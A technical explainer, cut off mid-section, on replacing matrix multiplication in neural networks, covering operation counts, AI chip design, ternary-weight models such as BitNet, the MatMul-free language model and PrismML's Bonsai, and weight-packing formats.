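# Alternatives to matrix multiplication in deep learning and their possible effect on AI progress

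## What matrix multiplication does in a neural network and what could replace it

Matrix multiplication, or matmul, combines two tables of numbers into a third by multiplying pairs of entries and adding up the products. In a neural network, one table holds the data passing through the network, and the other usually holds the weights, the numbers it learns during training. Matmuls make up most of the arithmetic in neural networks and nearly all of it in modern language models, and chipmakers design AI chips to do them fast.

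Some researchers have tried to replace matrix multiplication to make AI cheaper. One approach restricts the weights to -1, 0 and +1, so that a chip can add instead of multiplying. Others turn multiplication into addition using logarithms, read answers from stored tables, or build networks out of logic gates or tree-shaped layers that skip most of the computation. If the basic operation became ten times cheaper, the same money and electricity might train a larger model or run more copies of an existing one, and AI could improve faster than the people planning for it expect. Some laws measure a training run by its number of arithmetic operations, and that number would also measure something different from before. How much of this would happen depends on what matrix multiplication does inside a network and how much of the actual cost it accounts for.

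### A layer is a matrix product

A neural network is made of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and puts out another. In the most common kind, the fully connected or dense layer, every input is linked to every output, and each link has its own weight. A small example in NVIDIA's documentation has four inputs and eight outputs, so it has 32 weights. To compute an output, the layer multiplies each input by the weight on its link to that output and adds up the results. This is called a weighted sum, or dot product. The numbers that the network computes from its inputs and stored weights are called activations.

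With inputs x₁ to x_d, output i is x₁W₁ᵢ + x₂W₂ᵢ + … + x_dW_dᵢ, where W₁ᵢ is the weight on the link from input 1 to output i. The shorthand for all the outputs is y = xW.

Take a layer with three inputs and two outputs, and feed it two examples, one per row:

```
inputs X (2 × 3)     weights W (3 × 2)     outputs Y (2 × 2)

  2   -1    3          0.5     1              6      -1
  1    4    0          1       0              4.5     1
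                       2      -1
```

The top left output comes from the first row of X and the first column of W: (2 × 0.5) + (-1 × 1) + (3 × 2) = 6. The output beside it uses the second column: (2 × 1) + (-1 × 0) + (3 × -1) = -1. The second row of X is multiplied by the same weights and gives 4.5 and 1. A real layer does this with thousands of inputs and outputs. Between layers, the network applies a simple function to each number separately, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Without that step, stacking layers would add nothing, because multiplying by two matrices in a row is the same as multiplying by a single different matrix.

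### Counting the work

Each output above took three multiplications, each followed by an addition to a running total. Engineers call that pair a multiply-accumulate and by convention count it as two operations. Multiplying an m-by-k matrix by a k-by-n matrix produces mn outputs that need k multiply-accumulates each, so NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* puts the total at 2mkn operations. That makes 24 for the example above. A strict count would be 20, because the first product in each sum doesn't need an addition, but the difference is negligible at realistic sizes. When the numbers are in floating-point format, as they usually are in neural networks, each operation is called a FLOP.

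The same count gives a rule of thumb for whole models. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During inference, which means running a finished model, each token passes through every dense layer, and each weight takes part in one multiply-accumulate, or two operations. Training takes more computation because, after the model predicts the next token, a backward pass works out how each weight should change to reduce the error. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook How To Scale Your Model (2025) by Jacob Austin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, shows that the backward pass needs two more matrix products per layer, each the same size as the original one. One gives the correction to the layer's weights, and the other carries the error back to the layer before. Each weight therefore takes part in two operations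 forward and four backward per token, so a training run takes about 6 × parameters × tokens operations, where "parameters" means the number of weights.

Meta's Llama 3 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. *Scaling laws*, an online chapter on the subject, gives the same figure. A single NVIDIA H100, a widely used AI chip, would take about 1,200 years to perform that many operations at its peak 16-bit rate. For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel blocks, the count should include only the weights that a token passes through.

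Developers care about this number because it roughly predicts how good the model will be. A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates a model's error to its size, training data or training compute, and the curves that fit best are power laws. *Neural Scaling Laws* describes a form in which one part of the error shrinks as A/N^α, where N is the number of parameters and A and α are constants fitted to experiments. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues estimated α at about 0.076. At that value, doubling a model's size reduces this part of the error by about 5 percent, and reducing it tenfold would take a model some ten trillion times larger. Because the returns are steady, a developer can fit a curve to small models and extrapolate to larger ones. According to *Scaling laws*, Meta's own fit gave 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens as the best use of its compute budget, close to what the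 company then built.

An operation that uses fewer computing resources could lead to a more capable model in this way. But those curves describe networks that use ordinary matrix products. Changing the operation requires fitting a new curve, which may lie higher or fall more slowly than the old one.

### Weights times activations, and activations times activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which contain two kinds of matrix product that look alike as equations but behave very differently when researchers try to replace them.

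A transformer's dense layers multiply activations by weights that stay the same for every input once training ends. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Scalable MatMul-free Language Modeling* that these layers contain nearly all of a transformer's parameters.

Attention is the part of the model that lets one token draw on others. Dense layers first compute three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. The model then takes the dot product of a token's query with the key of each token before it to get a score for each pair. Softmax turns these scores into positive shares that add up to one, and the token's result is the sum of the values weighted by these shares. In matrix form, the model multiplies a matrix of queries by a matrix of keys, then a matrix of shares by a matrix of values. All of these matrices are activations, which the model computes from the text,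 so they change with every text.

Which sort of multiplication requires more operations depends on the length of the text. For training a model with the usual proportions, How To Scale Your Model gives 96BTD² operations per layer for products with weights and 12BT²D for attention, where B is the number of texts processed together, T is their length in tokens, and D is the width of the model (how many numbers represent each token). The ratio of attention to products with weights is therefore T/(8D). In a model 8,192 wide, attention requires an eighth as many operations as products with weights at 8,192 tokens, and an equal number at about 65,000.

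The weights in the dense layers don't depend on the input, so an engineer can round them to a few values, precompute tables from them, or wire them into a circuit in advance. Attention multiplies matrices that are both computed from the input, so neither can be prepared this way. Several methods therefore keep attention's matrix products. As Zhu and colleagues point out, ShiftAddLLM does this, rewriting only the weights of dense layers in a form that needs less computation. BitNet, the best-known language model with ternary weights, also keeps them. At T = 8D, such methods leave half of the training arithmetic unchanged, and a larger share on longer texts. Removing matmul from the whole model also requires replacing attention with something that does the same job without matmul.

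### Why chips favour the operation

Matrix multiplication suits hardware for two reasons. It is regular, repeating the same multiply-accumulate in an order known beforehand, with no branching. It also reuses its data heavily. In the example above, each weight was used for both rows of input, and each input was used for both outputs. For an m × k matrix times a k × n matrix, *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) counts 2mkn operations and mk + kn + mn numbers read or written. Doubling all three dimensions multiplies the arithmetic by eight but the traffic by only four, so in larger products a chip does more work with each number it fetches. *How To Scale Your Model* calls this property extremely unusual and gives it as a large part of the reason people use architectures dominated by matrix multiplication.

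Google's TPU, a chip built for neural networks, exploits the reuse directly. Its core is a systolic array, which Google Cloud's *TPU architecture* describes as thousands of multiply-accumulators connected in a grid. *Trapezoid*, by Yang, Emer and Sanchez, explains that each unit stores one number from the first matrix while columns of the second enter at the edge and move through the grid step by step. Each unit multiplies the numbers that reach it by the one it stores, and the partial sums travel along the rows until a finished dot product comes out at the side. A grid of P by P units performs P² multiply-accumulates per clock cycle while only P numbers enter and P leave. At the common size of 128 by 128, that is 16,384 multiply-accumulates for 128 numbers in. Wires run only between neighbours, so nearly all the area can go to arithmetic. But the design is rigid, and Yang and colleagues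 note that its efficiency falls sharply when many of the entries are zero, because the array spends time and energy multiplying zeros like any other number.

GPUs, the graphics processors on which most AI runs, started out as more general machines, but NVIDIA has since added tensor cores, units dedicated to small matrix products. For the H100, NVIDIA lists 67 trillion operations per second for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and roughly 990 trillion for 16-bit matrix products (half the advertised figure, which assumes a special pattern of zeros). For Rubin, its current generation, it lists 130 trillion and 4,000 trillion. The tensor cores' advantage has thus grown from about 15-fold to about 31-fold in two chip designs, though some of it is due to the narrower number format. An operation that cannot run on tensor cores starts with that speed disadvantage on today's hardware.

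ACM Queue observes that transformers have done well at least partly because training them uses parallel hardware efficiently. Their success then gives chipmakers reason to specialise further, which makes it hard to say how good matmul is in itself. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware.

### When arithmetic is not the limit

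The reuse disappears when one of the matrices has only a single row. The processor then loads each weight from memory and uses it in just one multiply-accumulate. This work is memory-bound, meaning that its speed is limited by how fast data reaches the processor, and the arithmetic units sit idle most of the time.

Text generation is the standard example of a task limited by memory speed rather than arithmetic. When Llama 3 8B writes an answer for one user on one H100, the chip must read all 8 billion weights for each new token. At two bytes each, the weights total 16 gigabytes, and reading them at the chip's memory speed of 3.35 terabytes per second takes nearly 5 milliseconds. The 16 billion operations per token take less than 0.02 milliseconds at the chip's peak rate. Even instantaneous multiplication would therefore barely shorten the user's wait.

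A system can read a model's weights once for several users by computing their next tokens together. *All About Rooflines*, another chapter of How To Scale Your Model, calculates that with 16-bit numbers, arithmetic becomes the limit only above roughly 240 tokens at a time on a TPU v5e and 300 on an H100. Training processes far more tokens than that at once, as does reading a long prompt, whose tokens are all available from the start. Both are therefore compute-bound, meaning that arithmetic limits their speed rather than memory access. Generation produces only one token at a time per user, so reaching 240 tokens takes 240 simultaneous requests, which *All About Transformer Inference* describes as difficult to gather outside bulk processing. Even that many requests would not help with attention, because each conversation has its own KV cache, which stores the keys and values of earlier tokens.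 Adding users therefore increases the data to read in proportion to the arithmetic.

Reducing the number of multiplications is therefore separate from reducing the number of bits used to store weights, although ternary weights do both. Storing weights in 8 bits instead of 16, with the arithmetic unchanged, halves the time spent reading them. In memory-bound work, the gain comes from this reduction in memory traffic, so a chip with ordinary multipliers can benefit.

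Even in compute-bound work, operation counts are a poor guide to running time. *Data Movement Is All You Need* (Ivanov et al., 2020) profiled the training of BERT, an early transformer, on NVIDIA's V100 chips. Matrix products made up 99.80 percent of the operations but only 61 percent of the running time. The remaining time went to steps such as softmax and normalization (rescaling activations to a standard range), which involve little arithmetic but move a lot of data to and from memory. If matmul had taken no time, training on that set-up would have run only about 2.6 times faster. The measurement is old, and programmers have since learned to merge these small steps so that data makes fewer trips to memory. Ivanov and colleagues themselves gained a factor of 1.3 over standard software that way.

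The imbalance persists, partly because matmul keeps getting faster while the other steps do not. *Integrated electro-optic attention nonlinearities for transformers* (2026) reports that in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, softmax accounts for 0.56 percent of the operations on texts of 8,192 tokens but 22 percent of the running time on an H100. Each of that chip's processor blocks can do 4,096 multiply-accumulates per clock cycle but only 16 exponentials, which softmax needs in large numbers. *Fused-Softmax for efficient quantized attention* (2026) estimates how many cycles attention takes per block of data on AMD's MI355X chip. With 8-bit numbers, the matrix products take 2,048 cycles and the other arithmetic takes 2,304. Using 4-bit numbers halves the time for the matrix products to 1,024 cycles but doesn't change the time for the other arithmetic. If the chip can do both kinds of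 work at once, this saves no time. If it must do one after the other, it saves about a quarter. These estimates cover only attention, and the dense layers have no softmax, but they show how soon other arithmetic can become the bottleneck as matmul gets faster.

### Three kinds of alternative

People file very different proposals under "replacing matrix multiplication", and it helps to sort them by what happens to the weighted sum.

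Some alternatives keep the weighted sum but compute it with simpler arithmetic. The mildest is quantization, which uses numbers with fewer bits and is already routine. Ternary weights, which can only be −1, 0 or 1, are close to the limit of quantization. Logarithmic arithmetic also belongs in this group, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so a chip that stores logarithms can multiply by adding. The layer still computes y = xW, but it restricts the values the numbers can take or uses a different circuit to combine them. Any loss of quality comes from the coarser values or from rounding.

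Other methods approximate the product. A lookup-table method splits a layer's input into short pieces, matches each piece to the most similar of a few stored patterns, reads the product of that pattern and the weights from a table, and adds up the results. In Computer Architecture Today, a blog for chip designers, Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind cite Stella Nera as an accelerator of this kind, which uses lookups and additions and has no multipliers. The tables depend on fixed weights, so the method suits dense layers much better than attention. Its error depends on how well the stored patterns cover the actual inputs, and each layer's error carries into the next.

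The most radical proposals replace the layer's matrix product with a different kind of computation. A network of logic gates combines bits with operations such as AND and OR, without any weighted sums. Fast Feedforward Networks, another example that Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg mention, arrange a layer as a tree and send each input down a single branch, so the amount of computation grows with the depth of the tree rather than the size of the layer. Choosing a branch at each fork still takes a small dot product, but the large product over all the weights is gone. Proposals of this kind could save the most, but they also benefit least from existing hardware and research, since tensor cores and existing scaling curves are of little use to them.

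The label "matmul-free" is confusing, because the dense layers in Zhu and colleagues' model still compute matrix products. They do it without multiplication, by using only 1, 0 and -1 as weights. The second column of weights in the worked example happens to have this form. To get its output for the first row, a chip can take the 2, ignore the -1 and subtract the 3, which gives -1, the same answer as before. A layer made entirely of such columns needs no multiplier circuits, and in that sense Zhu and colleagues can describe its matmul as eliminated. Mathematically it is still a matrix product, with the same shape and the same reuse of data, and an ordinary GPU can run it as one. The model's more drastic change is to replace attention with a recurrent network, which carries a running summary from token to token. The network updates this summary by multiplying lists of numbers entry by entry,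 which does require multiplication but is not a matrix product.

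## The case for removing multiplications: ternary weights and the MatMul-free language model

A chip multiplies two binary numbers by adding shifted copies of one of them, so a multiplier circuit is essentially a stack of adders. If every weight in a network is ternary, meaning -1, 0 or +1, a single adder can replace the multiplier. Several groups have built language models on this idea, for different reasons. Zhu, Eshraghian and colleagues want to remove every matrix product that needs a multiplier, including those in attention, and run the resulting models on new kinds of chip. Microsoft's BitNet team keeps the ordinary transformer but uses ternary weights in its dense layers. PrismML, a company that grew out of research at Caltech, releases ternary models mainly because they are small enough to run on a laptop.

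### Inside a ternary layer

BitNet derives its ternary weights from ordinary ones. The layer takes the mean absolute value of all its weights, divides every weight by that mean, and rounds the result to the nearest of -1, 0 and +1. Here is a layer with four inputs and two outputs:

```
weights W         W ÷ 0.5          ternary codes

 0.9  -0.2        1.8  -0.4          1    0
-0.6   0.7       -1.2   1.4         -1    1
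 0.1  -0.8        0.2  -1.6          0   -1
 0.3   0.4        0.6   0.8          1    1
```

The absolute values add up to 4.0, so their mean is 0.5. Any weight whose absolute value is below half the mean, 0.25, becomes 0, and the others become +1 or −1, depending on their sign.

Suppose the inputs are 4, 1, -3 and 5. For the first output, the layer adds the 4, subtracts the 1, skips the -3 and adds the 5, which makes 8. It then multiplies by the mean, 0.5, to return to the original scale and gets 4.0, where the unrounded weights would have given 4.2. The second output is 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, or 4.5 after scaling, where the unrounded weights would have given 4.3. The layer still needs one multiplication per output, but only one however many inputs it has, so a layer with 4,096 inputs does one multiplication per output instead of 4,096.

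BitNet also rounds the inputs to 8-bit whole numbers so that the adders can be small. It first scales each token's activations so that the largest becomes 127. In the example, it multiplies the inputs by 25.4 and rounds them to 102, 25, -76 and 127. The first sum is then 102 - 25 + 127 = 204, and undoing both scalings gives about 4.02.

Ternary rounding is crude. In the first column, 0.9 and 0.3 become the same weight. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* that rounding a trained model this way can make it much worse. They instead train the model with the rounding in place, so that the other weights can adapt to it.

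### Training through the rounding step

The usual training method fails on such a layer. It adjusts each weight according to how a slight change in that weight would affect the error. But a slight change nearly always leaves the rounded value, and therefore the error, unchanged, so the calculated correction would be zero for almost every weight.

The straight-through estimator gets around this. For each ternary code, the training program stores an ordinary number called the latent weight. On the forward pass, it rounds the latent weights and computes with the resulting codes. On the backward pass, it treats the rounding step as if it did nothing and applies the correction for each code directly to its latent weight. In the example, the latent weight 0.3 has the code 1. If each training step lowers it by 0.02 and the mean stays at 0.5, it moves to 0.28 and then 0.26 without affecting the output.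 At 0.24 it falls below the threshold of 0.25, and its code changes to 0. The latent weight accumulates many small corrections, which together determine when the code changes.

Since most corrections change no codes, developers use a higher learning rate than usual, which makes each correction larger. Zhu and colleagues set the rate to 0.004 for their 370-million-parameter ternary model and 0.0003 for the transformer they compared it with. Ma and colleagues also used a high learning rate and found that ternary models often train more stably than ordinary ones.

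Latent weights can also cause trouble after training. Sahai, Raj and Srivastava (2026), in *Lost in the BF16 Cast*, found that three laboratories round latent weights to a coarse 16-bit format before converting them into the codes that users download. This rounding can return a weight that has only just crossed its threshold to where it started, which undoes what the model had learned. The researchers fine-tuned the small ternary model Falcon-E-1B on school mathematics problems at a very low learning rate. It answered 58.8 percent correctly in the required format before conversion and 0.8 percent after. Much of the loss was in the format, since counting the last number in each answer, whatever its form, gave the converted model 47.1 percent. The researchers detected no loss at the learning rate that Falcon-E's developers recommend. Skipping the 16-bit step also avoided most of the damage.

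Ternary training therefore saves much less than ternary inference. The computer has to store and update a full-sized latent weight for every code. To compute the correction to each weight, it also has to multiply activations by error signals, neither of which is ternary. This product takes two of the six training operations per weight and token, so a third of the training arithmetic in dense layers would need real multipliers even on a chip designed for ternary weights.

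### Replacing attention with a recurrent unit

Attention multiplies activations by each other, and ternary weights don't remove those multiplications. Zhu and colleagues therefore first tried making the queries and keys ternary too, so that computing the attention scores would take only additions. A 370-million-parameter model built this way failed to converge, meaning that training never brought its error down to a stable, useful level. They suggest that activations include a few very large, important values that rounding does not preserve well.

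They then replaced attention with a simplified gated recurrent unit, or GRU, a type of recurrent network whose running summary of the text is called its state. In the standard GRU, weight matrices multiply the previous state at every step, so the network can't begin work on one token before it has finished the last. Zhu and colleagues took those matrices out. For each token, their version computes:

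```
f = σ(x W_f + b_f)                    forget gate
c = τ(x W_c + b_c)                    candidate
h = f ⊙ h_previous + (1 - f) ⊙ c      new state
g = x W_g + b_g                       output gate
o = (g ⊙ σ(h)) W_o + b_o              output
```

Here x holds the token's activations, every W is a ternary matrix, and every b is a list of learned constants. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and τ is a smooth version of the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. For lists of 1,024 numbers, this takes 1,024 multiplications, while multiplying one such list by a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix would take about a million.

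The forget gate sets how much of each entry of the old state to keep. If an entry of the state is 2, the candidate is 1 and the gate is 0.9, the new value is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9. With the gate at 0.1, it would be 1.1, with little of the old value left. The model also sets a minimum for each gate, which rises from layer to layer. Shiratsuchi, Tanaka and Tamukoh (2025), in *Reservoir Computing inspired Matrix Multiplication-free Language Model*, explain that this is meant to make early layers forget quickly and pick up short-range patterns, while later layers keep information for longer.

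Because the gates and candidates depend only on the current token, a GPU can compute them for a whole text at once during training, and it can also split up the remaining chain of state updates. During generation, the state stays the same size however long the text gets, whereas a transformer's KV cache grows with every token. But everything the model remembers has to fit into that state. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that recurrent models are known to be weaker on long texts and at looking up earlier details, and they point to hybrids with a few attention layers as a remedy. Such hybrids would bring back some of attention's matrix products.

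The rest of each layer is a gated linear unit, a standard component whose weights Zhu and colleagues also make ternary. Two matrices each expand the activations to about 2.7 times their original width. The unit applies τ to one result and multiplies that, entry by entry, by the other. A third matrix then shrinks the product back to the original width.

### The multiplications that remain

For a model of width d, the four matrices of the recurrent unit and the three of the gated linear unit hold 12d² weights, while the gates use fewer than 6d multiplications per token. At the 370-million-parameter model's width of 1,024, that is about 5,800 multiplications for 12.6 million ternary weights, or about one for every 2,000 weights. Normalization adds more operations because it squares every activation, divides by the result and applies a learned factor. The scaling steps before and after each ternary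 product also add more, and functions such as σ require exponentials or a table that approximates them.

A chip for this model would thus still need some multipliers, but far fewer. How much time and energy that would save depends on how much the multipliers were using, and the measurements on existing hardware give only indirect evidence about that.

### Savings on GPUs

Zhu and colleagues report cutting training memory by up to 61 percent, but they measured this against a plain implementation of BitNet's layer, not a transformer. The plain version writes activations to the GPU's main memory and reads them back several times as it normalizes and rounds them. Their version merges these steps and reads each activation once. This programming improvement would help any model with such layers.

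For inference they did compare with a transformer. At 13 billion parameters, their model used 4.19 gigabytes of GPU memory and took 695 milliseconds, while the transformer used 48.5 gigabytes and took 3,183 milliseconds. They had trained models only up to 2.7 billion parameters and filled the larger ones with random weights. Random weights are fine for measuring speed and memory, which hardly depend on the weights' values, but they can't show how good a trained model would be. Much of the difference in memory comes from storing each weight in fewer bits. Thirteen billion weights take 26 gigabytes at 16 bits and about 3.3 gigabytes at 2 bits, so a transformer with ternary weights would get most of the same memory saving without giving up attention.

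### Results on Loihi 2

The most striking energy figures come from Loihi 2, an experimental neuromorphic chip from Intel, whose design borrows from the brain. Each chip has 120 small cores that have their own memory, work independently, and send each other only nonzero values. Zhu and colleagues put each of the 24 layers of their 370-million-parameter model on its own chip. They compared it with two transformers of similar size on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA board for robots and other devices. Their appendix also gives results for a transformer of the same size as their model on an H100.

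| Model and hardware | Generating, 500 tokens: tokens per second | Energy per token (mJ) | Reading, 16,000 tokens: tokens per second | Energy per token (mJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MatMul-free 370M, Loihi 2 | 59.4 | 70.8 | 11,637 | 3.4 |
| Alireo 400M, Jetson | 14.3 | 723 | 1,440 | 11.5 |
| Qwen2 500M, Jetson | 13.4 | 791 | 3,617 | 5.3 |
| MatMul-free 370M, H100 | 13.4 | 10,100 | 84,600 | 0.9 |
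| Transformer 370M, H100 | 22.4 | 5,500 | 60,500 | 3.8 |

The Loihi system generated tokens about four times as fast as the Jetson board and used about a tenth of the energy per token. The Loihi figures leave out the layers that convert between tokens and activations, which would take another seven chips. To fit the model onto Loihi 2, Zhu and colleagues had to convert its activations to whole numbers. Its benchmark scores fell by less than 1.5 percent with 16-bit activations and by more than 12 percent with 8-bit ones, so the hardware results are based on 16-bit activations.

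These savings probably come from where the memory is placed. Each Loihi 2 core stores its weights beside its arithmetic circuits, so the system avoids the transfers from main memory that dominate generation on a GPU. The recurrent unit also helps, because each core keeps a small, fixed-size state instead of a growing KV cache. The savings can't come from small weights, because Loihi 2 has no 2-bit format and stores each ternary weight in 8 bits.

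On the H100, the MatMul-free model generated text more slowly than the transformer, at 13 tokens per second against 22, and used nearly twice the energy. These results are weak evidence about either design, because neither model came near the chip's limits. An H100 can read 370 million 16-bit weights in about 0.2 milliseconds, which would allow more than 4,000 tokens per second, so the time probably went on starting thousands of tiny operations one after another. The figures for reading text are more informative because the chip had enough work to do. The transformer was faster up to 8,000 tokens and the MatMul-free model was faster at 16,000, as expected when the transformer's computation grows with the square of the length and the MatMul-free model's grows in proportion to it. At 16,000 tokens, the H100 also read text seven times as fast as Loihi 2 and used about a quarter of the energy.

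Zhu and colleagues also built the adder-only design on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rewire. At the 370-million-parameter model's width, one layer took 112 milliseconds, or 2.7 seconds per token for 24 layers. The card drew 13.65 watts while working and 13.64 while idle, so the additions used almost no extra power. But because the card was so slow, each token still took about 37 joules, more than three times what the H100 used. The prototype received only 8 bits at a time from memory, and its ternary unit accounted for 99 percent of the processing time. They project 1.75 milliseconds per layer if the chip used the full 512-bit connection and the ternary unit did many additions in parallel. At the same power, that would reduce the energy to about 0.6 joules per token, a little below the Jetson's.

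### BitNet after 2024

Most later work has adopted ternary weights and kept attention. The BitNet team's first ternary model appeared in *The Era of 1-bit LLMs* (2024), which included a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens. It also predicted that ternary weights would particularly benefit mixture-of-experts models, which do little arithmetic per token but need a lot of memory. With smaller weights, a developer could fit such a model on fewer chips and spend less time moving activations between them.

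In 2025 the team released BitNet b1.58 2B4T, which has 2 billion parameters and was trained on 4 trillion tokens. Its average benchmark score was close to that of the best ordinary model in the comparison. Ma and colleagues reported that it used 0.4 gigabytes of memory, not counting the table that turns tokens into activations, compared with 1.4 to 4.8 gigabytes for ordinary models of 1 to 2 billion parameters. On a CPU, it took 29 milliseconds per token, while the others took 41 to 124.

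They also estimate, from published energy figures for arithmetic, that it uses 0.028 joules per token, about a twelfth of the figure for Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Microsoft's product page, *BitNet b1.58 2B4T*, gives a smaller reduction in energy use for the team's CPU software, 55 to 82 percent depending on the hardware, or a factor of roughly two to six. The comparisons differ, but an estimate that counts only arithmetic would be expected to overstate a ternary model's savings, because it leaves out energy uses that ternary weights don't eliminate. The page also gives a speed of 5 to 7 tokens per second on ordinary CPUs for a 100-billion-parameter variant, though Microsoft does not appear to have released a trained BitNet of that size.

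Ternary weights have been harder to use efficiently on GPUs. Ma and colleagues note that GPUs and their standard software generally lack fast support for multiplying ternary weights by 8-bit activations, so the team had to write its own software.

The fully MatMul-free design has had fewer successors. Shiratsuchi and colleagues adapted it using reservoir computing, an older technique in which part of a network keeps random weights that training never changes. They fixed the matrix that computes the candidate and shared it among all layers, and in a second version did the same with the two gate matrices. They also merged some steps to cut memory traffic. Together, these changes removed up to 19 percent of the parameters, 9.9 percent of the training time and 8.0 percent of the inference time, with similar benchmark results. Their version also uses a fixed random matrix to restore some of the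 candidate's dependence on the previous state, which Zhu and colleagues had removed from the GRU.

### PrismML's Bonsai models

Commercial interest in ternary models picked up in 2026, with companies promoting them mainly as a way to save memory and power. PrismML (2026) launched in March with an 8-billion-parameter model whose weights are all -1 or +1. It claimed that the model was 14 times smaller and 8 times faster than ordinary models with as many parameters, and used a quarter to a fifth of the energy. Amir Salek, an investor who founded Google's TPU programme, called power "the ultimate bottleneck" for data centres. In April PrismML (2026) added ternary models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The largest takes up 1.75 gigabytes by the company's count, compared with 16.4 for a 16-bit version.

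PrismML described its first models as having a native 1-bit structure, but unlike Microsoft, it did not train its ternary models from scratch. The model card for *Ternary-Bonsai-8B-gguf* lists Alibaba's Qwen3-8B as the base model, so the expensive part of the training had already taken place with ordinary matrix multiplication.

In July, PrismML moved to a model with 27 billion parameters, which takes about 54 gigabytes in 16-bit form. *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026) offered a ternary version of 5.9 gigabytes for laptops and a binary version of 3.9 gigabytes that fits on an iPhone 17 Pro. In September, PrismML claimed in *Introducing Bonsai 2 27B* that a new ternary version kept 98.2 percent of the original's average benchmark score, up from 95 percent. The company reported that it used 0.714 milliwatt-hours (about 2.6 joules) per token on an RTX 4090, a graphics card for home computers, and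 described this as 40 percent more efficient than a full-precision model with 8 billion parameters.

The newest release is Bonsai 2.5, from November 24. PrismML's *Introducing Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B* reports 291 tokens per second on one H100, using a technique in which the model drafts several tokens at once and then checks them. An H100 could generate only about 62 tokens per second if it had to read 54 gigabytes of 16-bit weights for each one. Drafting would speed up the 16-bit model too, so ternary weights account for only part of the difference, but shrinking the weights ninefold clearly helps when memory limits speed. Ternary weights brought no visible advantage on this chip when it was reading a prompt, where arithmetic limits speed. PrismML reports 3,200 tokens per second for that task, while the chip's peak rate for 16-bit matrix products would allow about 18,000.

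### The largest ternary models

The largest ternary language model so far appears to be a converted one. *CAT-Q* (2026) turned ten existing models into ternary ones in at most 60 hours on eight A100s, an older NVIDIA chip. The largest, a mixture of experts from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, has 235 billion parameters and uses 22 billion of them for each token. It would need 470 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but needs only about 51 at 1.75 bits, including scaling factors, so it would fit in the memory of a single 80-gigabyte chip. The BitNet team had predicted this benefit for mixture-of-experts models, although *CAT-Q* also found that such models lose more from ternary rounding than dense models of similar size.

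Models trained as ternary from the start are much smaller. *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs* (Georganas, Heinecke and Dubey, 2026) surveys 29 ternary models. The largest that it describes as trained from scratch is BitCPM-CANN, with 8 billion parameters. The survey also includes Maple, a mixture of experts with 20 billion parameters, about 1 billion of which are used for each token. The distinction matters for making training cheaper, because a converted model shows that a finished network can do without most of its multiplications, but the original training still used all of them.

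### Storing a weight in fewer than 1.58 bits

A ternary weight has three possible values, which don't fill a whole number of bits. The simplest format gives each weight 2 bits and leaves one of the four combinations unused. A denser format treats five weights as the digits of a base-3 number. The 3⁵ = 243 possible numbers fit into the 256 values of one byte, so each weight takes 1.6 bits. *Spectra 1.1* (2025) describes packing schemes of both sizes and reports that they speed up inference on several kinds of CPU. In practice, developers store weights in blocks of 128, which isn't divisible by five, so the average rises to 1.625 bits per weight. Scaling factors take additional space. PrismML uses one 16-bit factor for every 128 weights, which adds 0.125 bits per weight.

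Advertised model sizes don't always match the file size. PrismML lists its 8-billion-parameter model at 1.75 gigabytes, based on the theoretical 1.58 bits per weight plus scaling factors. The version it distributes for llama.cpp, a popular program for running models at home, uses a 2-bit format and takes up about 2.2 gigabytes.

The figure of 1.58 bits is the minimum only when -1, 0 and +1 are equally common. Georganas and colleagues at Intel found that they usually aren't. Zeros made up 30 to 51.5 percent of the weights in the 29 models. In BitNet b1.58 2B4T, the share was 42 percent. If its latent weights followed a bell curve, the rounding rule would produce 31 percent zeros, so training seems to leave more weights near zero than a bell curve would.

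Their format stores one bit per weight to mark whether the weight is zero, and a second bit for the sign only if it isn't. The eight codes in the worked example include two zeros, so they take 8 + 6 = 14 bits, or 1.75 per weight. If a share z of a model's weights are zero, the format needs 2 - z bits per weight. It takes less space than packing five weights to a byte when z exceeds 0.375, as it did in 26 of the 29 models. In eight of them the codes took less than 1.58 bits per weight, and the lowest was 1.485.

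Compared with 2-bit storage, this made text generation up to 1.18 times as fast on CPUs and 1.27 times as fast on Intel's GPUs. On an eight-core laptop chip with plenty of memory bandwidth, it made generation slower, because the cores couldn't unpack the weights as quickly as the memory delivered them.

Georganas and colleagues also publish the instructions their software runs, which still include multiplication. On a server CPU, the inner loop uses 17 instructions to process 32 weights. Most of them find and unpack the weights, and only one does the layer's arithmetic. That one is an ordinary multiply-add that handles all 32 weights at once, so replacing it with an addition would still leave 17 instructions. On Intel's GPUs, the software converts the ternary codes back into 16-bit numbers and passes them to the chip's matrix multiplication units.

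## The case for cheaper arithmetic: logarithms, additions and lookup tables

Ternary weights avoid multiplication by restricting the network, so developers have to train or convert a model to use them. Another approach is to leave the model alone and change how the chip computes products. If the new arithmetic is accurate enough, it should work with existing models, and in attention as well as dense layers. Developers also wouldn't need a new scaling law, since the network would behave much as before.

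### Multiplying by adding exponents

A logarithmic number system stores each number as a sign and a power of two. The number 8 is 2³ and 16 is 2⁴, so a chip can multiply them by adding 3 and 4, which gives 2⁷, or 128. Other numbers have fractional exponents. For example, 6 is about 2^2.585 and 5 is about 2^2.322, so their product is about 2^4.907, or 30.

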